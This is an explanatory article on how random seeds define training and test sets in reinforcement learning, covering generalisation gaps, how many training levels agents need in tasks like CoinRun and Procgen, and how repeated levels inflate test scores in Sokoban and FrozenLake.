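# Train and test splits over random seeds and goal positions in reinforcement learning

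## What a random seed decides in a reinforcement learning experiment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most research takes place in simulators, such as video games, grid mazes and physics engines with a robot arm. A simulator can start each attempt with the agent or its goal in a different place, and an integer called the random seed usually determines the starting situation. Researchers train the agent on situations from one group of seeds (the training set) and test it on situations from another (the test set) to find out whether it has learned the skill or only the cases it practised on.

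An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs an action or a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the initial state until success, failure or a time limit, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Later rewards often count for less. In a maze used in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), the only reward is 1 at the goal and each step multiplies it by 0.99, so an agent that needs 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.86 to 0.84.

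The standard theory, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also includes an initial-state distribution, which gives the probability of each state in which an episode might begin. The best policy has the highest average return over this distribution. The initial state normally includes the positions of the goal and the agent. According to *Explore-Go* (2024), tasks differ only in their starting state in several environments of two popular test suites, Procgen (procedurally generated video games) and Minigrid (small grid worlds).

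### From an integer to an episode

A random number generator deterministically turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Gymnasium's *Create a Custom Environment*, a tutorial for a widely used Python interface to simulators, builds a small grid world that uses such a generator. At the start of each episode, the code draws a random cell for the agent and another for the target, redrawing the target's cell until it differs from the agent's. The agent sees both positions and can move one cell in any of four directions, but not past the edge of the grid. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

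The tutorial's grid is 5 by 5 by default, but an 8 by 8 version is a useful example because its configurations are easy to count. The agent can start in any of 64 cells and the goal can be in any of the other 63, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 equally likely configurations. If the start cell is fixed, 63 configurations remain, one per goal. When a step limit ends failed episodes with a return of 0, the mean return over a set of configurations is the share in which the agent reaches its goal.

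Suppose seed 17 puts the agent in column 2, row 5. The next two random numbers give the same cell, so the code discards that pair and draws another, which puts the goal in column 6, row 1. After that, nothing in the grid is random, so the policy alone determines the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions). The shortest successful trajectory takes eight moves. Running seed 17 again gives the same start and goal.

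Other simulators keep drawing random numbers during the episode, for example to model gusts of wind or a slippery floor. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) analyse tasks in which all the random numbers ξ₀, ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on can be drawn before the episode begins. The initial state is a fixed function of ξ₀, and each later state is a fixed function of the previous state, the policy's action and the next ξ. Once these numbers are drawn, the policy determines the whole episode, as it does in the grid. Kirk and colleagues still distinguish randomness within an episode from the "context", which is whatever picks out a level (one concrete layout of the task, including start and goal) and stays constant throughout an episode. The context can be a seed, an ID or a list of parameters. They let the randomness within an episode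 vary each time because nobody controls it in the real world.

Gymnasium's *Env*, the reference page for the interface, recommends passing a seed once, right after creating the simulator, and never again. Each later reset continues the same random sequence and so produces a new start and goal. An agent that trains this way for 10,000 episodes on "seed 0" will see roughly 3,700 of the grid's 4,032 configurations. A researcher who wants a training set of exactly ten levels has to pass one of ten chosen seeds at every reset.

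### Run seeds and environment seeds

Training the agent also involves chance. Its neural network starts with random weights, it explores by trying random actions, and its learning algorithm typically samples at random from stored experience. The run seed is the integer that fixes all of this, and a training run is one complete training of an agent from scratch. The environment seed is the integer the simulator uses to generate an episode's start, goal or layout.

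Some papers use separate seeds for the agent and the environment. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), a grid experiment with five runs, the agent seed controls things such as network initialisation and exploration, the environment seed controls the starting state, and a third seed picks the starts for 1,000 evaluation episodes with the network frozen. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperating agents, trains on about 12,000 worlds from environment seeds 301 onward, plots validation curves on seeds from 100 onward, and takes every reported score from seeds 201 to 300. All the methods it compares share a separate run seed, 42. Each score therefore describes one trained policy on 100 unseen worlds, and the paper presents its comparisons as conditional on that one run seed.

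The task in Reveron-Fonseca's *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) is to pick up a red ball on a 7 by 7 grid, with 64 maps for training, 32 for validation and 64 for testing. The trained policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same agent can succeed on a map once and fail on it the next time. A separate seed controls this sampling during evaluation, which lets Reveron-Fonseca measure how much of a score is due to chance in the sampling.

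The terminology is inconsistent, though. Reveron-Fonseca's "training seed" fixes the initial weights, the order of the maps and the sampling of actions during training, so it is a run seed. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) use the term for an environment seed, which generates a start or goal for the agent to practise on. They vary the number of these seeds from 1 to 100 and average the results over five runs.

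If a paper reports only "5 seeds", the number could refer to five training runs, each with an unlimited supply of starts, or to five training levels or five test levels. Five runs is the most likely meaning, but a reader can't be sure. Five runs give some idea of how much the outcome of training varies, but they don't show whether the agents met any new goals in the test. Five training levels in the 8 by 8 grid are 5 of its 4,032 configurations.

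Sometimes the same number seeds both the agent and the environment. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) averages over three seeds, each of which sets the network weights, the sampling of actions, the initial states and the shuffling of experience. Listing these is clearer than reporting only "three seeds", but if one run goes badly, nobody can tell whether poor initial weights or unlucky initial states caused it. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on training language-model agents, each main result comes from one run with seed 0, and the environment seed for training is also 0 (1,000 is added to it for validation). Only the appendix makes clear that 0 is used for both.

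Patterson and colleagues give another reason to seed the agent and the environment separately. They imagine comparing two agents that differ only in one extra part of the network, both run with a global seed of 0. The bigger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the generator is at a different point in its sequence when the simulator draws a starting position. The two agents therefore begin in different places and see very different data. With separate generators for the agent and the environment, both agents get the same starting positions, which cancels part of the noise and lets the comparison use far fewer runs.

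### Why one seed leaves nothing to generalise over

An agent generalises if it does well on cases it didn't train on. If the 8 by 8 grid always uses the configuration from seed 17, there are no such cases. The agent can earn the full return by replaying a fixed list of eight moves, without using the goal's position. Finding that list takes some work, since four actions over eight moves allow 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, but testing on seed 17 again can't distinguish an agent that memorised the list from one that learned to walk to a goal.

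Zhang, Ballas and Pineau argue that simulators in general are deterministic programs whose only noise comes from the seed. They conclude that with a fixed seed and enough data, a learning method will encounter all of the noise, and memorisation becomes inevitable. On Atari games, for example, a program named Brute searches for a good fixed sequence of actions and ignores the screen. In results from 2015, it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games, as Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

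Researchers nevertheless trained and tested on the same environment for a long time, partly because the classical problem is to learn to act well in one environment while acting in it, with no separate test stage. Another reason was that overfitting to data was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, according to *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011), because a simulator can generate unlimited fresh data for every evaluation.

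Their paper still warned of a different danger, that designers would tune their algorithms to a familiar benchmark. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" for Mountain Car, a classic task of driving a car up a hill, could simply contain the optimal policy from the start and beat every competitor that actually learns. They proposed evaluating algorithms on many environments drawn from a distribution instead, such as helicopter-hovering tasks with an unknown wind in each trial. Their agents keep learning during the trial, whereas in the tests discussed here, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot, the agent gets no further training on the test levels.

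An agent trained on only a handful of starts can overfit them, however many more the simulator could produce. By 2018, both studies led by Zhang were explicitly splitting seeds into training and test sets. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues gave each maze a level number that doubled as its random seed, and drew separate pools of numbers for training and testing. They ran a test worker alongside training that never passed anything back to the learner. The number of seeds needed in the training pool has to be found by experiment.

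### The generalisation gap

With the seeds split, the natural measure is the difference between the two average returns. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau define it for N training seeds and M test seeds as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, \text{train}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(\pi, \text{test}_j)$$

where R(π, train_i) is the return of the policy π in the episode that begins from the i-th training seed's initial state, and likewise for the test seeds. They set M to 100 throughout. In ordinary supervised learning the order is the other way round, test error minus training error, because there a low number is good.

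The memorised list of eight moves illustrates the formula. If the start stays in column 2, row 5, and only the goal varies, there are 63 configurations. The agent trained on one of them, with the goal in column 6, row 1, and its mean training return is 1. On the other 62, it succeeds only when the goal happens to be one of the seven cells it crosses on the way to the training goal. Its mean test return is therefore 7/62, or about 0.11, and the gap is 0.89. Kirk and colleagues note that the gap is always exactly 0 when training and test levels are identical, so the old custom of testing on the training seed could never have exposed the problem.

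A test on new seeds can use the training distribution or a different one. In an in-distribution test, the same generator produces the new levels with the same settings, as when the grid supplies new starts and goals from its 4,032 configurations. In the other kind of test, the experimenter changes the distribution, for example by placing the goal in the left half of the grid during training and in the right half during the test, or by adding walls that were absent in training. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau call the first within-task generalisation and the second out-of-task generalisation. Wang and colleagues divide the generalisation gap in a similar way. Their intrinsic error is the difference between the average return on the training episodes and the expected return under the same distribution, and it arises because any training sample is finite. Their external error is the additional difference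 caused by shifting the distribution. The size of the whole gap is at most the sum of the sizes of these two errors.

Wang and colleagues class the error in a 2018 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues as mostly external, because the numbers of training and test levels differed, although the difficulty settings came from one distribution. Kirk and colleagues treat the same design in Procgen, with 200 randomly chosen training levels and a test on the full range, as a same-distribution test. Their convention is more useful because the size of the training set doesn't change what the generator can produce. It also separates failures that call for different remedies. When an agent fails on new levels from the same generator, more training seeds are the obvious thing to try. If an agent has trained only on goals in the left half of the grid, even practising on every goal there gives it no experience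 of the right half.

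## How many training seeds an agent needs before it handles new goals

An agent needs from about five to more than 100,000 training seeds, depending mostly on the task. Much of the evidence dates from 2018 and 2019, when several groups trained the same algorithm on training sets of different sizes and compared the agents on new levels. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues reviewed three of these studies in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and noted that more training seeds improved generalisation in all three.

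### From an endless simulator to a finite training set

Researchers can turn an endless simulator into a finite training set by restricting its resets to N chosen seeds. In Procgen, they do this by setting the first level and the number of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the usual split, with 200 training levels numbered 0 to 199 and test levels from 200 up, with no upper limit.

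An agent trained on a fixed set of levels plays the same ones many times. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right of the level. With an unlimited supply of levels, an agent played about 2 million of them in 256 million training steps. At the same pace, an agent limited to 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and one limited to 16,000 levels would play each about 125 times.

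With this much repetition, an agent can do well in training by storing what worked on each level. On the 8 by 8 grid, an agent that stores a separate move for every combination of its own cell and the goal's cell needs 4,032 entries. The shortest route in a random configuration has 5.3 moves on average, so the routes for ten training levels fill about 53 entries, or 1.3% of the table. An agent that uses only the direction of the goal has eight cases to learn: the goal is directly left, right, above or below, or in one of the four diagonal directions. Four well-chosen levels cover all eight cases, because each diagonal route ends in a straight stretch. A neural network can learn the table, the rule or something in between, and both the table and the rule give a perfect training return.

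Networks usually memorise something looser than a fixed list of moves. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent on only ten mazes with long corridors. On one of those mazes it collected the maximum reward, even when the simulator repeated its previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. But when it started elsewhere in the same maze, it struggled for the whole episode and achieved nothing, and in an unseen maze it spent all 200 steps near its starting corner. The researchers describe this as a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small deviations from familiar routes.

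### Experiments with 1 to 100 seeds

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau compared agents trained on 1 to 100 seeds in several simple control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link pendulum. The seed changes only the starting state in these two tasks. In Reacher a two-link arm moves its tip to a goal point, and in Thrower the agent throws a ball into a box. In these tasks the seed also changes the goal position. The researchers used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action, for CartPole and Acrobot. For Reacher and Thrower, where actions are continuous, they used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

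Their average test returns, with no noise in the observations, were as follows. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, coordinates | 89.7 | 131.3 | 105.7 | 145.5 | 122.4 |
| CartPole, pixels | 19.4 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 16.4 | 21.7 |
| Acrobot, coordinates | −130.4 | −118.7 | −95.0 | −100.6 | −107.5 |
| Acrobot, pixels | −128.1 | −109.8 | −87.2 | −96.8 | −83.6 |
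| Reacher | −11.3 | −27.2 | −13.8 | −11.8 | −11.4 |
| Thrower | −99.1 | −74.4 | −52.3 | −52.7 | −49.8 |

The pattern is clearest in Thrower, where test return improves by almost 47 points between one training seed and five, and by only 2.5 more between five and 100. The training and test curves come together at about five seeds. In Acrobot, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau estimate that an agent needs around ten seeds, although the coordinate version did slightly worse with 100 seeds than with five.

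They then made Thrower harder to see whether agents would need more training seeds. In ThrowerMulti, five boxes sit in random places, and the agent's observation includes a number identifying the correct one. Throwing the ball into any other box earns nothing. The agents still overfitted with 100 training seeds, and their test returns varied far more than in the original task. With a single seed, the test return rose a little at first and then fell as the agent specialised. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau describe the change as adding one free variable, but it seems to add more. If the boxes move from seed to seed, each seed sets five positions as well as the correct box, and 100 seeds give only about 20 examples of each box being correct.

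Agents needed even more training seeds with natural images. In another task, each "seed" was a handwritten digit hidden behind a mask. The agent had to name the digit by moving around the image and uncovering a small window at each step. Even with 10,000 training images, the gap between its training and test returns was larger than for a baseline that saw the whole image at once.

The Reacher row is odd. Taken literally, it means that one training goal is as good as 100 and that adding a second more than doubles the loss. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would do this and then disappear by ten goals. The table gives no spread, but if it averages five runs, as the paper's curves do, a couple of failed runs would be enough to explain the result. Three runs at −12 and two at −50 average −27.2. In another column of the table, which shows results with strong noise added to the observations,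 the agents with 1, 5, 10 and 100 seeds all got worse, while those with two seeds improved from −27.2 to −24.6. A policy that barely uses its observations would behave like this, which suggests that some of the two-seed runs never learned the task.

Results from a single training seed are also unreliable because they depend heavily on which seed is drawn. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) uses this variation by training each Minigrid agent on one level and testing it on 1,000 unseen ones, because training on several levels would have clustered the scores around the average. To find the threshold, a study therefore has to draw new training seeds for every run and report the spread of scores for each number of training seeds. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did both in their main experiment.

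### Testing for memorisation with random rewards

An agent can score poorly on new levels without having memorised the old ones. In supervised learning, researchers test for memorisation by giving training images random labels and checking whether the network can still fit them. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau adapted this test to reinforcement learning by randomising the reward. They divided one state variable, such as the angle of CartPole's pole, into three equal bins. With probability p, a bin received a random multiplier between −1 and 1, which applied to every reward the agent earned there. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. They trained the agent on the altered rewards and evaluated it on the original ones.

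A random multiplier averages 0 and an untouched bin has a multiplier of 1, so over many seeds the average multiplier is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 0 = 1-p$$

At p = 0.5 the reward averaged over seeds is half the true reward, and an agent that learns one policy for all seeds can still learn it. At p = 1 the average is zero, so an agent can learn only each seed's own multipliers. With a single training seed there is no averaging, and the agent can earn a high training return by fitting that seed's three fixed multipliers.

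The results matched this reasoning. With one seed, the agents learned the random reward, most visibly at p = 0.5 and p = 1. With 100 seeds, they couldn't memorise all the multipliers and learned the true signal instead, except at p = 1, where performance collapsed. Thrower behaved similarly. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau acknowledge that CartPole is a weak case, because any policy that finds a positive reward and prolongs the episode to collect more of it will also balance the pole.

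How much an agent can memorise depends heavily on its network and the amount of training, and some agents can memorise far more than 100 seeds. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues ran a similar test on mazes containing objects worth +1 or −1, flipping the sign of each object's reward with probability p. At p = 0.5 the signs in the training levels give no information about those in the test levels, so good test scores are impossible. In the simplest mazes, agents with convolutional networks (which apply the same filters across the whole image) earned 2.0 out of a maximum of 2.1 in training on 1,000 levels with random signs, and 1.2 on 10,000. Their test rewards were about −0.1. These agents trained for up to a billion steps, and the scores come from the best three of 20 training jobs, whereas the CartPole agents trained for 10,000 episodes.

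### Thousands of levels in mazes and video games

Without the sign flips, convolutional agents in the same mazes reached the full training reward of 2.1 whether they trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, but their test rewards were −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, respectively. These figures are for a 9 by 9 room that is empty except for a few objects. For this room, 1,000 levels is a safer estimate than the 100 that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues say are enough, because the test reward at 100 levels in their table is only a little over half the maximum. The larger mazes with corridors needed more than 1,000 levels.

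CoinRun needed even more training levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each on eight set sizes from 100 to 16,000 levels, and on unlimited levels. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each final score over 10,000 episodes. They compared a basic network of three convolutional layers with a deeper one. They also tested the deeper network, with an added memory component, on RandomMazes, where the agent searches for a goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells and sees only the 9 by 9 patch around itself. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in training and in testing.

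| Training levels | CoinRun, basic network | CoinRun, deeper network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 32,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 93.1 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

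At 4,000 training levels in CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance is under two points with the deeper network and almost 12 with the basic one, so the number of levels needed depends on the architecture even within one game. In RandomMazes, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues call the gap sizeable even at 20,000 levels. In their table, it is about 12 points at 16,000 levels and 5.5 at 32,000, and it disappears only at 128,000.

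In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the training return, whereas in supervised learning training performance usually falls as the training set grows. They attribute this to the easy levels in a large set, which help the agent learn skills it can use on hard ones.

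In another experiment, each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level in a fixed order whenever it succeeded, much as in an Atari game. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in random order at test time, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

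### The 200-level convention and newer results

Training agents on many different numbers of levels for every new algorithm takes a lot of compute, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommended a single training-set size for each of Procgen's modes: 500 levels in hard mode and 200 in easy mode. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number. These sizes deliberately leave a gap between training and test performance that a better algorithm could narrow. If an agent trained on 200 levels does badly on new ones, the small training set may be the only reason.

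Recent papers still use the convention, with variations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 200 easy levels and reports significant differences between training and test scores for algorithms such as PPO in all the games. In hard mode, *Impoola* (2025) uses 1,000 levels, while *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500. Hard-mode test scores from two papers may differ because one agent trained on twice as many levels.

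The most direct recent repeat of the level-count experiments is on Super Mario Bros. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They used three reward schemes, which made the agent a "runner" that only finishes levels, a "killer" that also earns reward for defeating enemies, or a "collector" that also earns it for coins and power-ups. These are the shares of test levels each agent won:

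| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The result agrees with the older work up to 10,000 levels. Beyond that, the trend differs by agent, as the runner plateaus, the collector keeps improving and the killer gets worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer may get worse because every agent trained for the same total number of steps. With 50,000 levels, each level came up less often, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running or collecting. A curve produced with a fixed training budget mixes the effect of more variety with the effect of less practice per level. Separating them would take a second set of runs in which the training budget grows with the number of levels.

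The win rates are also generous, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. If every level were equally hard, an agent that wins 10% of its attempts would win 65% of levels (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is the runner's win rate with 50,000 levels. The test set also differs somewhat from the generator's usual output, because it contains only levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies.

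### Why the number depends on the task

The number of training seeds an agent needs depends partly on how much each seed changes. In Reacher a seed sets a goal point and a starting position, while in a maze it sets the whole layout. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), a study of moving robot policies from simulation to real machines, notes that the number of samples needed to cover the possible settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per coordinate, a goal on a flat surface has 100 possible positions, but five boxes on that surface have ten coordinates and so 10¹⁰ arrangements. Agents that find a rule need far fewer samples than that, but this growth explains why ThrowerMulti is so much harder than Thrower. It also explains why *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) can train on 20 settings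 in tasks that mostly have two varying parameters, while Procgen studies use hundreds of levels.

When a training set is very small, the choice of levels also matters. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, studied a competition that gave entrants two levels per game and kept three hidden. Even the best entries did no better on the hidden levels than an agent acting at random. In their own experiments on a game based on Zelda, the first two levels together contained three types of enemy, and agents trained on them never won. Agents trained on the first and fourth levels, which had fewer types, completed levels consistently.

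The number of seeds an agent needs also depends on the form of its observations. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau saw no overfitting in CartPole when the input was the cart's and pole's coordinates. When the input was images, the test return stayed near 20, about what random actions achieve, at every number of training seeds. An agent that sees pixels has to learn where the relevant objects are before it can learn what to do about them, and with few levels it can instead recognise a level by some irrelevant detail. Pixels don't always require more seeds, though. In Acrobot, agents trained on pixels did about as well as agents trained on coordinates, after ten times as many training episodes.

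Robot models that learn by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, have a similar problem. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks, many recent models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that some of them execute a memorised trajectory and don't rely on what the camera shows. According to *RageVLA* (2026), the well-known model OpenVLA solved none of the tests in which the objects had moved. To address this, *RageVLA* rearranges the demonstrations so that objects appear at random positions, and gives the policy those positions as an input.

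If an agent can't observe the goal, training on more seeds can teach it to search efficiently, but no number of seeds can teach it the direct route to a new goal. This is true in the 8 by 8 grid if the agent sees only its own cell. It is partly true in RandomMazes, where the goal is often outside the 9 by 9 patch the agent sees, so the agent has to explore and remember where it has been. By contrast, Reacher's observation includes the goal's coordinates and the offset from the arm's tip to the goal. A policy that shrinks the offset works for every goal within reach, so a few training goals are plausibly enough there.

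The learning method can raise or lower the number of training seeds an agent needs. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau made their agents also predict the next state and reward, a gap between training and test performance appeared in Reacher, and the existing gap in Thrower widened. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues narrowed the gap with standard techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights and masking random patches of the image. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these techniques.

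With enough prior knowledge, a single training setting can be enough. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call generalisation from a few settings impossible without such structure. They assume that the agent observes the setting c (a friction coefficient, say, or a parameter of the reward) and knows how a small change in c would alter the next state and the reward. Each transition recorded in the training setting c₀ can then be converted into an approximate transition for a nearby setting. In the simplest case, where c doesn't affect the movement, the converted reward is

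$$r + \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0)$$

and the agent trains on these extra samples as if it had visited the other settings. The error in the estimated values grows with the square of the distance from c₀, so the method covers a neighbourhood and not the whole range. It also needs a reward that changes smoothly with c. A Reacher-style penalty for distance from the goal mostly meets this condition. The grid's reward of 1 in a single cell doesn't, because moving the goal by one cell switches the reward from 1 to 0 with nothing in between.

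## When test cases with new seeds are not really new

Researchers who train an agent on seeds 0 to 199 usually test it on seeds from 200 up and describe the test levels as unseen. But two different seeds can generate the same start, goal and layout, so some test levels may also appear in training. *Leveraging weights signals* assumes that each seed gives a different version of the environment, and its Minigrid experiments rely on different seeds to keep the test levels out of training. The assumption probably does little harm there, since each agent trains on one level and few of the 1,000 test levels are likely to repeat it. Repeats can be common when an agent trains on hundreds or thousands of levels.

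### The chance that a new seed repeats a training level

Suppose a generator chooses among K configurations with equal probability. For any given test configuration, a single training seed produces a different one with probability 1 − 1/K, and N independent training seeds all produce different ones with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴺ. The expected share of test cases that also occurred in training is therefore

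$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}$$

A larger test set has the same share of repeats, because the number of test seeds doesn't appear in the formula. In the 8 by 8 grid, K is 4,032 if both the start and the goal vary, and 63 if only the goal does.

| Training seeds | Start and goal vary (K = 4,032) | Only the goal varies (K = 63) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8% | 95.9% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | over 99.9% |
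| 10,000 | 91.6% | over 99.9% |

With 200 training seeds and a varying start, a test on 100 new seeds will repeat about five training levels, which hardly matters. With a fixed start, the same test is nearly worthless as a measure of generalization, because an agent that memorized a separate route to each training goal and failed on every other goal would still succeed in 96% of the test episodes. Moderate overlap is harder to notice. With a varying start and 1,000 training seeds, an agent that solves every training level but only half of the new ones would get a test return of about 0.61 instead of 0.5.

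Repeats also reduce the number of distinct training configurations. In the larger case, 200 seeds give about 195 distinct configurations and 1,000 seeds give about 890. About 75 seeds are enough for an even chance that two give the same configuration, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Goals with continuous coordinates, as in Reacher, almost never repeat exactly, but a new goal can still be very close to an old one.

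Many generators favour some configurations over others. If configuration i has probability pᵢ, the expected share becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^{N}\right]$$

Suppose the grid's generator put half of its episodes into 40 favoured configurations and spread the other half over the remaining 3,992. An agent trained on 200 seeds would have seen 92% of the favoured test cases and 2.5% of the others, or 47% overall, compared with 5% under the even generator. Unevenness can also lower the overall share, because an uneven generator keeps producing rare configurations that the agent hasn't seen, even after the training set covers all the common ones. Researchers seldom know the probabilities, so it is more practical to generate the levels and count how many test configurations also appear in training.

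### Repeated boards in Sokoban and FrozenLake

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, made such a count by comparing the starting positions in their training and test sets. They train language models to pick from a menu of available moves. In their Sokoban puzzles, the player has to push one box onto a target on a 6 by 6 board, which some models receive as text and others as an image. FrozenLake is a slippery 4 by 4 grid with holes to avoid, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

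| Test set | Size | Also in the training pool |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, text | 512 seeds | 246 (48%) |
| Sokoban, images | 124 distinct boards | 104 (84%) |
| FrozenLake | 512 maps | 226 (44%) |
| Countdown | 1,024 problems | 32 (3%) |

In the image version of Sokoban, the 65,535 training seeds generate only 21,495 distinct boards. If the generator were equally likely to produce every board, there would be about 22,800 possible boards, and 94% of new draws would repeat a training board. Chen and colleagues found a lower share when they searched for new boards. Of the 5,881 further candidates they checked, 4,828 (82%) matched a training board. A generator that produces many boards only rarely would explain this difference.

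These counts cover every board that an agent could have met in training, but an agent meets far fewer in a single run. The basic image-based runs lasted 200 iterations with 32 puzzles in each, so an agent practised on at most 6,400 puzzles, a tenth of the pool. If the generator produced every board equally often, those puzzles would include about a quarter of the benchmark boards. It produces some boards more often than others, which raises the true figure, though not above the 84%.

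### Whether the repeats raised the scores

Chen and colleagues also built a sealed set of 1,024 image Sokoban puzzles. They excluded any puzzle whose walls, target, box and player position all matched a puzzle in the training pool, the benchmark or the set they used for choosing between models. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training method | Benchmark | Sealed puzzles | Drop |
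|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7% | 76.7% | 7.0 points |
| Imitating a teacher that reads the board as text | 83.1% | 75.2% | 7.9 points |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 81.2% | 4.7 points |

Every model did worse on the sealed puzzles, as one would expect if the agents had memorised boards. But Chen and colleagues warn that memorisation may not be the only cause of the drop. They threw out the 82% of candidates that matched a training board, which left puzzles that the generator rarely produces, and these may be harder. The size of the drop also suggests another cause. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 76.7% on new boards. If it had practised a quarter of the benchmark boards and solved all of those, its benchmark score would have been less than six points higher, but the actual difference was seven. Memorised boards could account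 for all of it only if the agent had practised rather more than a quarter of the benchmark and solved nearly every board it had practised.

In FrozenLake, the overlap made almost no difference. The menu-picking model solved 18.5% of the 512 evaluation maps and 17.7% of 1,024 sealed maps, and a variant that writes out its reasoning before choosing solved 14.6% and 15.1%. This is weak evidence that repeats are harmless, because the training was short and models that solve fewer than one map in five have probably memorised very little.

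In Countdown, the main model fell from 44.4% on the original test to 42.2% on 2,048 previously unused problems, and the other models fell by similar amounts. The 32 repeated problems can't explain the drop, because each run drew about 3,200 problems from a pool of 100,000 and so would have trained on about one of the 32. More likely, the original test problems happened to be slightly easier.

A cleaner experiment on Sokoban would choose the held-out boards before training, at random from both common and rare boards. One agent would train on the pool without them and another on the full pool, and both would be tested on the held-out boards. Any advantage for the second agent beyond the noise between runs would come from having trained on those boards.

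### Rotated and mirrored copies

Even among the sealed Sokoban puzzles, 728 of the 1,024 are rotated or mirrored copies of boards in the training pool. The number with a match in the pool rises to 914 if the comparison also ignores where the player stands within the area it can reach without pushing the box. Chen and colleagues note that the player's position can still matter, because a longer walk to the box uses up some of the 15 moves allowed. They conclude that neither the benchmark nor the sealed set shows whether the models can handle new puzzle structures.

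The same applies to the 8 by 8 grid. Most configurations belong to a group of eight equivalent ones, given by four rotations, each with or without a mirror reflection. With 200 training seeds, 5% of test cases have an exact copy in training, but about 32% have an exact, rotated or mirrored copy.

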